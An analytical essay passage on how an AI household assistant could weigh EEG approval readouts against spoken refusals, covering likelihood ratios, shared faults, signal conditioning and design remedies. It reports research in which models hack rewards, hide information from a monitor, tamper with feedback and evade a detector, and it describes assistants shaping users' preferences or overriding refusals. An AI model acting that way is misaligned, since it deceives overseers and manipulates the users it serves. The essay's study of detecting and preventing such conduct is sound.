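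Even when this condition holds, high readouts and a spoken yes should tend to go together across all occasions, because both depend on what the user wants. The condition excludes any other link between them, but several are possible. A bad day at work could lower the readout and make the user refuse everything. A user who sees the readout in an app might adjust their answer to it. If the manufacturer trained the decoder on moments the user had labeled "I liked that", the decoder has learned to predict what the user says, including what they say out of politeness.

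Independence matters because it makes evidence simple to combine. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) shows that the ratios of two pieces of evidence multiply if the pieces are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Two such pieces that each favor a hypothesis therefore favor it more strongly together than either does alone. Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* develops an account of independent support partly inspired by the 19th-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that the weights of independent arguments should add up. The logarithms of the likelihood ratios of independent evidence do add up.

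Evidence from different physical channels is not necessarily independent. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective with a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and a trace of type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others in each case, so each clue alone points to La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so together the clues point away from La Jolla. This happens even though a hair and a blood test have almost no technology in common. Likewise, an assistant is not justified in multiplying the likelihood ratios from a microphone and an EEG headband just because the devices have little in common.

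### A refusal and a high readout

Suppose that before the user answers, the assistant considers it equally likely that they do and don't want the cake, which makes the odds 1 to 1. The user says no on 25% of the occasions when they want something and on 75% of the occasions when they don't, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for wanting the cake. A newly trained decoder gives a high readout on 80% of the occasions when the user wants something and on 20% of the others, which is a ratio of 4. If the two are independent, the new odds are

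1 × 1/3 × 4 = 4/3

and the probability that the user wants the cake is 4/7, or 57%. The readout has outweighed the refusal.

Suppose the assistant then spends several months doing something pleasant after every high readout, and this training makes the readout high on half of all occasions regardless of what the user wants. The decoder works as before on the other half. The readout is then high on 90% of the occasions when the user wants something (50% plus half of 80%) and on 60% of the others (50% plus half of 20%), so the ratio between the two rates falls from 4 to 1.5. If training continued until the readout was always high, the ratio would be 1 and the readout would provide no evidence of what the user wants.

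| State of the signal | High readout if the user wants the cake | High readout if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of wanting it after a spoken no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4/7 (57%) |
| Partly conditioned | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1/3 (33%) |
| Fully conditioned | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1/4 (25%) |

A manufacturer that tested the decoder only on things people wanted would conclude that the decoder had improved, since it now detects 90% of them instead of 80%. An assistant that kept using the original ratio of 4 would put the probability that the person wants something at 57% when it is 33%.

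In the partly conditioned case, a low readout is still as strong a sign of disapproval as it was before the training. Low readouts occur on 20% of wanted occasions and 80% of unwanted ones with the fresh signal, and on 10% and 40% after the training, so the ratio is 1/4 both times. Training toward approval has made only signs of approval less informative. The reverse would be true for an assistant that rewards disapproval, for example by canceling things.

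### Why three high readouts are not worth 64

The headband might produce three high readouts within a minute while the user looks at a picture of the cake. Multiplying their ratios is correct only if their errors are unrelated, but the readouts could all be affected by the same fault in the headband or decoder, or by the user's mood. With the fresh decoder, an assistant that multiplied the ratios anyway would get 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and would be 96% sure that the user wanted the cake even after the refusal.

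Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, shows how much a shared fault can matter. The paper starts from a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a source of evidence is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and gives random answers. Claveau objects that faulty sources in science usually err in the same direction every time. For example, an economist who computes a misleading correlation twice from the same data will get the same number both times.

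The fresh decoder fits this model if it works on 60% of occasions and is faulty on the other 40%, when high and low readouts are equally likely. The combined likelihood ratio of several high readouts then depends on what kind of fault they share:

| | One high readout | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each readout has its own chance of a fault | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| All share one fault, which makes them random | 4 | 7 | 13 |
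| All share one fault, which pushes them in the same direction | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the readouts share a fault that always pushes in the same direction, the second and third add no evidence. Chewing or conditioning could be such a fault. Three high readouts from the partly conditioned signal have a combined ratio of 1.5, the same as a single readout, if the training affects either all of them or none. Multiplying their separate ratios would give about 3.4.

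Bovens and Hartmann found that two reports from one source can sometimes be stronger evidence than two reports from separate sources. If a source is probably random, agreement between its reports suggests that it isn't. For a decoder that has only a 20% chance of working and otherwise gives a high readout one time in five, two high readouts from the same device have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, compared with about 5.1 for two separate devices. This advantage disappears in Claveau's version, where even a faulty source gives consistent reports.

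Claveau found exceptions to the rule that more independent evidence is stronger, but only for sources with less than an 18% chance of being reliable. Claveau and Grenier later found exceptions even for sources that are probably reliable, and concluded in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that the rule is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Philosophers also disagree about how to measure partial independence. None of this justifies the ratio of 64, which holds only if the readouts share no faults at all.

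Evidence can look more varied than it is. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, researchers using both light and electron microscopes reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artifact. According to Stegenga and Menon, the methods had relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples, which they call an inferential bottleneck. But a conclusion that depends on a bottleneck can still be true. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues used six kinds of tests to argue, correctly, that DNA carries hereditary traits in bacteria. Critics fairly objected that all six used the same purified material, which might have contained some protein.

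A household assistant's decoders could share errors from their training labels. If the manufacturer added an infrared sensor to the EEG headband but trained both decoders on the same polite ratings, the two could agree only because both had learned to predict politeness. If a person speaks through an implant and an approval decoder uses the same electrodes, one failing electrode could distort both the spoken refusal and the readout meant to check it.

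### What a successful decoder has found

All these figures are valid only if the decoder's hit and false-alarm rates from testing still apply when someone uses it at home. To build a decoder, researchers typically put people in a known mental state and record their brain activity, which is a forward inference from the state to the activity. Using the decoder requires the opposite, a *reverse inference* from the activity to the state. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of a pattern that appears when people report anxiety. Anyone who later infers anxiety from that pattern is assuming that it doesn't also appear in other states.

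Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, used a large database of brain imaging results to estimate how strongly activity in a brain region indicates a particular mental process. Such inferences are never logically certain, but they can provide some information, and they provide more when the region responds selectively. If activity in a region accompanies many different mental processes, observing it hardly raises the probability of any one of them.

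The fresh decoder's false-alarm rate of 20% applies only to the mental states that the researchers compared with approval. If other states that occur at home, such as remembering a birthday party, raised that rate to 40%, the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate would drop from 4 to 2 before the assistant had conditioned any brain signals.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticize another common inference, which goes further than this. Their name for it is the *decoder's dictum*, and it holds that if researchers can decode some information from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. The dictum is attractive because if a brain region represents something, there must be a way to read it out, and the simple weighted sums that most decoders use resemble what a neuron could do with its inputs. So when a weighted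 sum works, the information seems to be in a form that the brain itself can use.

Ritchie and colleagues consider the dictum false because researchers rarely know which information a decoder uses. Their main example is the primary visual cortex, one of the best-understood parts of the brain. Decoders can identify the tilt of stripes in a picture from fMRI, but nobody is sure how, because fMRI is too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that respond to each angle. The decoder may be using small chance variations in how the scanner samples those columns, large-scale biases in the brain's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the picture.

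Decoding accuracy can even mislead researchers about which brain region is mainly responsible for processing a feature. In one study, a decoder identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, but only 65% from a region that specializes in motion. Failing to decode information from a region also doesn't prove that the information is absent. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show that certain areas strongly represent the identity of faces, yet researchers could not decode identity from fMRI of the same areas. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) describe successful decoding more modestly, saying it can reveal whether a brain region contains particular information in a format that the decoder can exploit.

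At first, this doesn't seem to matter for an assistant. Ritchie and colleagues point out that engineers who use brain signals to move a cursor or a prosthetic limb don't need to claim anything about what the activity represents. Similarly, the likelihood ratio for wanting cake depends only on how often the readout is high when the user wants cake and how often it is high when they don't. A decoder that relied on a side effect of approval, such as a slight change in alertness, could still have a ratio of 4.

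The difference matters again in a closed loop. Olza and colleagues note that when the decoder's output serves as a training signal, any mismatch between what it detects and what the brain uses affects what the training reinforces. If the decoder detects alertness, rewarding high readouts could make the user more alert around cake without making them want it more. Alertness would then no longer be usable evidence of approval, because something other than approval could produce it.

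### The case against trained signals, step by step

The worry about using readouts as separate evidence can be set out as an argument:

1. Readouts are informative because they bypass the user's choices.
2. When an assistant acts on a readout, it reinforces the brain activity behind it.
3. Reinforced activity reflects what the assistant did in the past.
4. Readouts that an assistant has acted on therefore lose weight as separate evidence of what the user wants.

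A signal isn't informative about what a person wants just because it is involuntary, though enthusiasts for passive signals often assume so. Kim, for example, considers error-related potentials attractive as a reward because the brain produces them "automatically and involuntarily", so the robot can learn without interrupting anyone. But blinking is also mostly involuntary, and it doesn't show whether someone wants cake. Signals that take deliberate effort can be very informative, as with the implant that decodes attempted speech with over 99% word accuracy.

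Bypassing choice has a different advantage. A user may refuse cake to be polite, because they misheard the question, or because they always say no to the first offer. These reasons need not affect the brain's response in the half-second after the picture of the cake appears. Claveau and Grenier describe evidence as varied when its sources share few reasons for being unreliable, and by that standard an involuntary signal can be a good complement to speech. The premise should therefore be that readouts are useful because they go wrong for different reasons than words do.

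The claim that acting on a readout reinforces it is plausible for some assistant designs but doubtful for others. Frequent rewards trained the puzzle players' brain activity, but nobody has shown that the slower, less regular help of an everyday assistant does the same. An assistant that used the readout only to decide when to ask a question might reinforce very little.

Reinforced brain activity reflects the assistant's past behavior almost by definition, but it can still be evidence of what the user wants if it differs between things the user wants and things they don't. A child's spoken "please" reflects years of reinforcement by parents, and it is still good evidence that the child wants something.

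A trained signal may also be accurate because the user has changed with it. In the face experiment, participants' ratings moved in the direction that the training had pushed their brain activity. After such training, a high readout could be good evidence that the user likes almond cake now, but little evidence of whether they would have liked it without the assistant. Stegenga and Menon stress that independence is relative to a hypothesis. The same readout can be strong evidence of what the user would enjoy tonight and useless for learning what the assistant has done to their tastes.

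The conclusion does not distinguish between two ways a readout can lose weight as evidence. The readout can become weaker, as in the partly conditioned example, where its ratio fell from 4 to 1.5 but it remained independent of the refusal. It can also become less independent because it shares a cause with other evidence. The three readouts of the same cake each had a ratio of 4, but they shared a fault. An assistant that knew the new hit and false-alarm rates could correct for a weaker signal by using 1.5 instead of 4. To correct for a shared cause, it would have to know what the pieces of evidence have in common.

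The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that acting on a readout can reduce its weight as evidence, by an amount that has to be measured. It gives no reason to ignore a conditioned readout altogether unless that readout has become equally common whether or not the user wants something.

### Why the assistant's own records may not settle it

Looking through months of the assistant's records for signs that the user's brain responses have changed can fail to measure the loss. Waggoner proved a result in 2026 that explains why. It concerns the experiment by Madduri and colleagues in which people steered a cursor with muscle signals while the decoder adapted.

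In that experiment, the researchers estimated how strongly each participant responded to the task by fitting a straight-line relationship to short stretches of data:

*u*ₜ ≈ *E* *x*ₜ

Here *x* is the state of the task, such as the positions of the target and cursor, *u* is the participant's muscle activity, and *E* is the estimated strength of the response. They treated changes in *E* from one stretch to the next as evidence that the participant was adapting. Waggoner shows that this inference is unsafe when the decoder changes over time, the state of the task depends on both the decoder and the user, and each estimate uses limited data. Different ways of behaving can then produce exactly the same series of estimates.

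The proof constructs one user who always responds in the same way and another who keeps changing, but whose changes cancel out in the sums used to calculate *E*. In a simple example with invented numbers, the target is 1 unit away and then 2 units away. A constant user responds with efforts of 1 and 2, and the fitted value of *E* is 1. A changing user responds with efforts of 1.4 and 1.8. The standard formula multiplies each effort by its distance, adds the results and divides by the sum of the squared distances, which gives (1.4 + 3.6) / 5, or 1 again.

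The opposite mistake is also possible, because the fitted *E* can change while the user's rule stays the same. If a user's effort is always the square of the distance, the fitted *E* is 1.8 at distances of 1 and 2. If the decoder gets worse and the cursor is usually 2 or 3 units away, *E* rises to about 2.7.

The theorem covers only what can be inferred from the estimates, so it does not prove that every possible analysis would fail. In these examples, anyone who looked at the individual efforts of 1.4 and 1.8 could tell the changing user from the constant one, at least if there were no noise. The theorem also does not suggest that Madduri's participants failed to adapt. Waggoner accepts that changing the decoder affected the user and decoder as a combined system, and attributes the ambiguity to the design of the experiment. Random decoder changes, unrelated to what the user is doing, could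 help separate the user's response from the changing situation, as could longer experiments that restart the decoder less often.

A household assistant can create the same ambiguity by choosing when to act. Suppose the readout for cake averages 0.4 in the morning and 0.8 in the evening. If the assistant suggests cake equally often at both times, the average readout when it makes a suggestion is 0.6. Once it learns to suggest cake only in the evening, that average rises to 0.8. The records would look much as if the user's brain had become conditioned, although only the timing of the suggestions has changed.

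Calculating a likelihood ratio requires separate information about when the user really wanted something. Even a perfect account of how the user's brain had adapted would not provide that information, and the assistant's records contain only readouts, actions and instructions.

### Signals that are hard to fake and signals that improve with practice

A defender of neural readouts can reply that people can easily falsify their words but not their involuntary brain responses. Someone might say no to the cake only to avoid an argument with a partner at the table. A very fast brain response may be harder to fake, although the countermeasure studies show that people can manipulate some involuntary signals.

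A brain signal that is hard to fake can still be conditioned. A user whose signal has been conditioned isn't pretending, and may not know that anything has changed. Being unable to control the signal could even make the problem worse, because a brain response that an assistant has rewarded for months is harder to undo than a careless yes.

A better objection is that training can make a signal more informative. In the imagined-speech study by Bhadra and colleagues, control rose from 55% to 70% over five days. If the decoder was equally accurate for both syllables, the likelihood ratio of each output rose from about 1.2 to 2.3.

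The household assistant could benefit in the same way. If practice raised the hit rate from 80% to 90% and lowered the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10%, their ratio would rise from 4 to 9. After a refusal, the probability that the user wanted the cake would be 75% instead of 57%.

In the speech study, the computer could check each attempt against the syllable the participant was supposed to imagine, so it did not reward mistakes. An assistant that does something pleasant after every high readout has no correct answer to check against, so it rewards false alarms as much as hits. This is how the false-alarm rate in the example could triple while the hit rate rose by only ten points. An assistant would be closer to the speech study if it sometimes asked users whether it had understood them, and counted a high readout as a success only if they said yes. Its readout might improve, but it would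 also depend more on users' answers and so be less useful as a check on what they say.

### Spoken instructions can change too

Assistants also influence what people say, which is the hardest objection to trusting words over brain signals. A user who gets a cheerful reply to every yes and three follow-up questions after every no may start saying yes more often. If past reinforcement makes a readout suspect, it should make the user's words suspect too.

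The objection is correct that spoken instructions are not a pure record of what people want. But refusals deserve less suspicion than high readouts, because the assistant in the example has trained the user toward yes. If half of all occasions now produce an automatic spoken yes, the user says no half as often as before, both when they want something and when they don't, so a refusal still has a ratio of 1/3. The assistant should therefore discount a spoken yes, as it should a high readout, but not a refusal.

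This would be different for a budgeting assistant that praised its user for turning things down. The refusals would then be weaker evidence of what the user wanted, and a high readout might be a useful hint that they were denying themselves something they really wanted.

The main problem with an assistant training words and brain signals at the same time is that their agreement becomes weaker evidence of what the user wants. Before any training, a spoken yes to an offer of cake, together with a high readout, would make it 92% probable that the user wanted the cake. If training has since made both responses automatic on the same half of occasions, the probability is only 60%, so an assistant that treated the agreement as double confirmation would be badly overconfident.

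If the automatic yes always affects both the words and the signal, a spoken no with a high readout would be as informative as it was at the start. The spoken no would show that the automatic yes hadn't occurred this time, so the high readout would keep its full ratio of 4 and the probability would again be 57%. If the training affected only the brain signal, the probability would be 33%. The assistant can't choose between these figures without knowing whether it has changed what the user says, what their brain does, or both.

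Speech has some practical advantages even when it has been influenced. People hear what they say and can correct it. They can also give reasons and set conditions, as in "no, but ask me again on my birthday". A headband can only output a number, and the user can't tell by introspection whether 0.8 is right.

### Acting against an instruction and asking again

How sure the assistant should be before it overrides a refusal depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If ordering an unwanted cake after the user has said no is five times as bad as not ordering a wanted one, the assistant should order it only if the probability that the user wants it is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the odds start even and the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, the readout would need a likelihood ratio above 15 to pass that threshold.

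The fresh decoder's ratio of 4 is far too low to pass the threshold. The best-tested approval-type signals have been right about 65% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.9 and raises the probability to only 38%. Three high readouts from the fresh decoder would pass the threshold if the assistant multiplied their ratios to get 64. But if the readouts shared a random fault, the probability would reach 81%, just below the threshold, and if they shared a bias, it would stay at 57%. In this example, wrongly treating the readouts as independent would be enough to make the assistant override the user.

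A more basic reason not to override the refusal is that the user may want the cake and still mean no. Someone who is trying to eat less sugar refuses desserts because they are tempting, so a high readout can be accurate evidence of temptation even when the refusal is sincere. An instruction is evidence of what a person wants, but it is also how they exercise their right to decide. The user has decided not to act on the temptation, so better decoding would make the assistant more certain of the temptation without giving it any more reason to order the cake.

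A readout too weak to justify acting can still justify asking again, which requires much less evidence because a mistaken question does little harm. If a question is about 30% as bad as missing a wanted cake, and the user answers it accurately, the assistant should ask whenever the probability that the user wants cake is above 30%. It would ask with the fresh signal (57%) and, just barely, with the partly conditioned one (33%), but not with the fully conditioned one (25%).

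The burden of a question should include more than the few seconds it takes to answer. If that burden were less than 25% of the value of a wanted cake, then by the same calculation even an assistant without headband data should question every refusal. A user who has to say no twice whenever their brain responds to a picture of cake may eventually give in, and that yes would be poor evidence that they had wanted the cake all along. It is reasonable for the assistant to ask one neutral follow-up question, but after a second no it should not ask again that evening.

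How the assistant asks also affects how useful the user's answer is as evidence. If it says "your readout was high, are you sure?", the user may change their answer because of the readout, and the answer is then no longer independent of it. The assistant would do better to ask first and explain why afterwards, as long as the user knows from the start that readouts can trigger such questions.

Readouts are most useful for delaying something the user has approved. If the user says yes to a nonrefundable holiday but the readout is low, the odds that they want the trip, using the example's numbers, are 1 × 3 × 1/4, a probability of 43%. Past training toward approval would not have weakened this warning, because a low readout goes against that training. The assistant should not cancel the holiday on that basis, but it has good reason to check with the user before it pays.

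## Ways to detect and limit the shaping of the signal

Checking with the user before paying for a holiday limits the damage from a misleading readout, but it doesn't show whether the assistant made the readout misleading. Designers can detect or prevent this in several ways, each of which has to deal with proxy failure, preference shift and gaming.

| Remedy | Proxy failure | Preference shift | Gaming |
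|---|---|---|---|
| A second decoder that never affects the assistant's actions | Reveals it if the two decoders have different flaws | Both readouts rise | Reveals tricks that fool only one decoder |
| Recordings and goals from before first use | Reveal it if someone measures the goal | Show a change but not its cause | Give an honest sample for comparison |
| Periods in which the assistant ignores the readout | Show how the user does without the help | The shift may outlast the pause | Leave the user nothing to gain |
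| Optimizing only the next step | Prevents long plans but not quick tricks | Removes one incentive but not accidents | No effect |
| Learning from reactions to actions not taken | Cancels distortions that affect all options equally | Fails if one option gains | Little effect |
| Confirmation before consequential acts | Lets the user object | The user sincerely agrees | Little effect |

No published experiment appears to have tested these remedies on an everyday assistant that reads brain signals. The closest evidence comes from work on language models, simulated agents and neurofeedback in brain scanners.

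### A second decoder

A manufacturer could install two approval decoders, let the assistant act on only one, and just record the output of the other. If the first decoder's output rises from 0.5 to 0.7 over three months while the second's stays at 0.5, the assistant has probably found something that raises the first for reasons other than approval, such as chewy food. This works only if the decoders have different flaws, so the second should have its own sensor and training labels.

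*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a separate measure can reveal. A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them, and it was rewarded both for correct test cases and for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write test cases that were correct but trivially easy, and its rewards rose. But its programs did badly on the researchers' own tests, which were not used in training.

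The assistant must not be trained on the second decoder's output. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network to detect when a simulated agent was tampering with its own feedback. The detector caught every run with tampering when the agent had never trained against it. The researchers then used the detector's output as a penalty in the agent's reward. The agent eventually learned to tamper in small steps, and in 46% of runs it tampered without setting off the detector. A company could cause the same problem by selecting versions of its assistant that produce high readouts from the second decoder. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system at all.

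Even a perfect second decoder would miss a lot. If the user has come to love desserts, both decoders' readings rise, and both are correct. Both also rise if the user enjoys every dessert but still wants to eat less sugar, and only a measure of that goal would reveal the conflict. If the assistant has conditioned the brain response that signals approval, both decoders may detect the same conditioned response. Clenching the jaw might fool an EEG decoder but not an infrared one, whereas deliberately recalling an infuriating phone call could affect both.

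### Baselines and pauses

Before the assistant starts work, the user can write down a goal and how to measure it, and the manufacturer can save the original decoder and record the user's responses to a fixed set of pictures. Repeating the test months later with the same pictures and the saved decoder will show whether the responses have changed.

A baseline doesn't show what caused the change, since people also change on their own. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. In the notation used here, an assistant influences a user's preferences if

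P(*g*₁, …, *g*ₜ | assistant) ≠ P(*g*₁, …, *g*ₜ | no action)

A manufacturer could estimate how much its assistant shapes users' brain signals by having randomly chosen customers wear the headband for three months before receiving the assistant, then comparing their signals with those of customers who received it immediately. This would give the average influence on customers but not the influence on any one of them, because nobody can be observed both with and without the assistant over the same three months.

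A user's old preference is more useful as a warning sign that the assistant may be shaping the signal than as a goal for the assistant to pursue, because an assistant that pursued it would resist even changes of mind that the user had good reasons for.

During a pause, the headband keeps recording but the assistant ignores the readout. Evoked approval should then disappear almost at once, while a conditioned response should fade slowly. Users who know about the pause have no reason to try to manipulate the decoder during it. If the assistant is a tutor, the student could solve new problems with the program switched off. Nagarajan recommends gradually withdrawing help in this way and measuring how results change with the amount of assistance.

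A pause doesn't reset the brain, however. Most of the change in the confidence experiment remained a week later. *Decoded fMRI neurofeedback can induce bidirectional behavioral changes within single participants* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2016) reports that the results of such training depended strongly on its order and direction. *Neurofeedback* cites studies in which changes in brain patterns were greater the day after training than immediately after it, and others in which symptoms kept changing for weeks or months. A readout that stays high or even rises during a pause could therefore still be caused by the assistant.

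### Looking only one step ahead

A tutor that considers only the next readout has no reason to accept early losses for later gains. But it also cannot plan a course of lessons, and its occasional trials can still change the student, as in the earlier example.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", takes the planning away from the program and gives it to an overseer:

score = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of later usefulness

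The tutoring program maximizes only the score of its next action, which is the readout plus the value the teacher places on the action's later usefulness. Suppose the teacher values a hint at 0.6 and a full solution at 0.1. A hint with a readout of 0.6 then scores 1.2, while a solution scores only 1.1 even with the maximum readout of 1. The program also gains nothing from changing the student so that later answers score higher. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a program trained this way has no incentive to control anything beyond the current step.

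The researchers tested MONA on a language model that reviewed loan applications. The model first summarized an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example, by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model did much worse, whereas the MONA version did about as well as before.

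A program trained with MONA gets less of the measured reward and will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

The method also requires the overseer to judge an action before seeing what it leads to. When the researchers instead scored each summary by the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it, the hidden signals returned. A readout recorded after the assistant acts is one of the action's consequences, so it cannot provide this advance judgment. It can still serve as the immediate reward, but then the assistant is still rewarded for a chewy dinner that raises the readout at once. MONA does not prevent such single-step tricks, which include flattery by chatbots.

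A short horizon can also conceal harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A recommender that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, but one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Feedback on actions the assistant did not take

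In *decoupled approval*, the assistant does one thing and learns from the user's reaction to another. Suppose it can propose dinner in silence or with slow music. The user's real approval is 0.6 for silence and 0.5 for music, but the music relaxes them and adds 0.3 to any readout taken while it plays. An ordinary learner records 0.6 for silence and 0.8 for music, so it chooses music.

A decoupled learner makes two independent random choices, which may be the same. It carries out one, shows the user a description of the other, and learns only from the reaction to the description. If music plays on half the evenings, it raises the readouts for both descriptions by an average of 0.15. The description of silence then averages 0.75 and the description of music 0.65, so the learner correctly prefers silence.

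Uesato and colleagues prove this for any distortion that adds the same amount to every answer. Let *k* be the action in the description, δ(*k*) the real approval, *c* the distortion and π(*k*) the probability that the program chooses *k*. The average learning step is proportional to

E[(δ(*k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k*)] = E[δ(*k*) ∇log π(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*)]

We can separate the expected values on the right because the program draws *k* independently of the action that causes *c*. The probabilities of all actions add up to one, so raising some must lower others. The last factor is therefore always zero, which leaves only the real approval.

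They tested the idea in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored its feedback, and the agent could push the blocks. The results below are averages over thousands of runs, and the ranges cover two learning algorithms:

| How the agent learned | Runs with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, one step ahead | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
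| Decoupled approval, one step ahead | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| True rewards, independent of the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Short-sightedness prevented most of the tampering even without decoupling. The short-sighted agent tampered only when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced one algorithm's tampering rate to 6%, the same as that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge actions that never happen.

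The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise approval specifically for themselves. Suppose that playing music makes the user fonder of music, so that the extra 0.3 goes only to the description of music. Music now averages 0.65 and silence stays at 0.6, so the learner chooses music. Preference shifts and conditioning tied to a particular food or song both work this way. Decoupling can therefore stop an assistant from gaining approval by putting the user in a good mood, but not by making them fonder of the particular things it provides.

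### Asking first

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupling with a simpler design in which the assistant describes each action and a person scores it before the assistant acts. The action cannot distort its own score because it hasn't happened yet. But few people want to approve every song and every change in the heating, so the assistant needs a rule for when to ask.

The Slow–Fast proposal by Nagarajan supplies the outline of such a rule. A supervising program, or gate, picks one of three modes at each moment:

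*m* = π(*E*, *U*, *S*, *F*, *G*)

Here *E* is the evidence from the decoder and *U* is the uncertainty, including signs that the signal no longer resembles the training data. *S* is the stakes, *F* is the user's state, such as fatigue or effort, and *G* is the goals the user or a clinician has set.

| Mode | When | What the assistant does | In the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Strong evidence and low stakes | Acts at once | Skips a song |
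| Guarded | Moderate uncertainty | Shows its confidence, ranks alternatives, takes a limited step or asks for a quick confirmation | Offers three dinners |
| Slow | High uncertainty or high stakes | Asks for explicit confirmation, waits or hands back control | Asks before booking the holiday |

When the stakes are high, the assistant must ask before acting, even if the evidence is strong. For example, it could not book the holiday without asking, even with a readout of 0.95. In rehabilitation, slow help can also mean leaving the patient to do more of the work.

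Nagarajan leaves the thresholds to each application. Proposed measures for testing the idea include how often users override the assistant, how long corrections take and how burdensome users find the confirmations. A study could also ask users whether they regard a finished sentence as their own.

The gate is vulnerable if it relies on a signal that the assistant may have trained. Conditioning could make the approving response stronger and more familiar, which would raise *E*, lower *U* and push the assistant toward helping quickly. The stakes are a safer input because designers can set them in advance without brain data. For instance, they could require confirmation for anything expensive, medical or irreversible.

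Confirmation works best against proxy failure when the question mentions the user's goal, as in "This dessert would put you over your weekly sugar limit. Order it anyway?" It does not catch a shifted preference, because the user will sincerely say yes. It also does not catch a user who faked annoyance to speed up an order, because that user does want the order.

### A test with randomized rewards

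A randomized test can show whether acting on the readout makes it less accurate. It could run as follows:

1. Draw lots to divide 40 topics, such as kinds of food and music, into two groups of 20.
2. For two months, do something pleasant after high readouts in one group. In the other group, do pleasant things just as often but regardless of the readout.
3. Then present 10 new options from each topic, which gives 200 cases per group, and record the readout for each.
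4. The next day, have the user make a considered choice about each option in writing, without the headband and without knowing the readout.
5. Count how often a high readout goes with a yes and a low readout with a no.

Suppose readouts match choices in 80% of the unreinforced cases and 70% of the reinforced ones. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

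√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.043

The gap of 0.10 is about 2.3 standard errors. If the rewards had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. With 50 cases per group, the standard error is 0.086, so the same gap is about 1.2 standard errors. A gap at least that large would then occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

This calculation assumes the cases are independent, but a decoder that misjudges one jazz song may misjudge the next one too. With a correlation of just 0.1 between cases from the same topic, the gap in the larger test shrinks to about 1.7 standard errors. Using more topics with fewer cases each would reduce this problem.

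The match rate can also hide a loss of information. In the earlier cake example, conditioning raised the decoder's hit rate from 80% to 90% and its false-alarm rate from 20% to 60%. If the user wants 80% of the options, the readout matches the choice in 80% of cases both before and after:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.80

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

Yet the likelihood ratio of a high readout has fallen from 4 to 1.5. Researchers should therefore report hits and false alarms separately.

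Comparing readouts with choices also cannot reveal a preference shift that changes both in the same way. But the same random draw allows a second comparison. If the user accepts 60% of the reinforced options and 45% of the others, the rewards have probably changed what they choose. Neither comparison would detect a change that affects all topics equally, such as a general tendency to approve.

A lower match rate in the reinforced group could mean either that the rewards conditioned the signal or that they gave users a reason to fake it. An interview or a period without rewards could help tell these explanations apart.

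### What users can consent to

Fiona Furnari and three colleagues propose a related trial in *Neurofeedback*, based on the experiment that changed how much people liked certain faces. Each participant would be trained to like some faces and dislike others, with a third set left untrained. One group would learn the training's purpose beforehand, one after the training but before rating the faces, and one not at all. If knowing the purpose weakened the effect, laws that require disclosure could protect people. If it made no difference, such laws would be inadequate, and if it strengthened the effect, lawmakers would have a reason to discourage disclosure.

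If a manufacturer is conditioning users by accident and doesn't know which preference it is training, it cannot disclose that preference. But it can tell buyers that the assistant may train their responses, and ask them to agree to baselines, pauses and randomized tests. It should get this consent before the first use, since the assistant may have influenced any approval the user gives later.

### What the law covers

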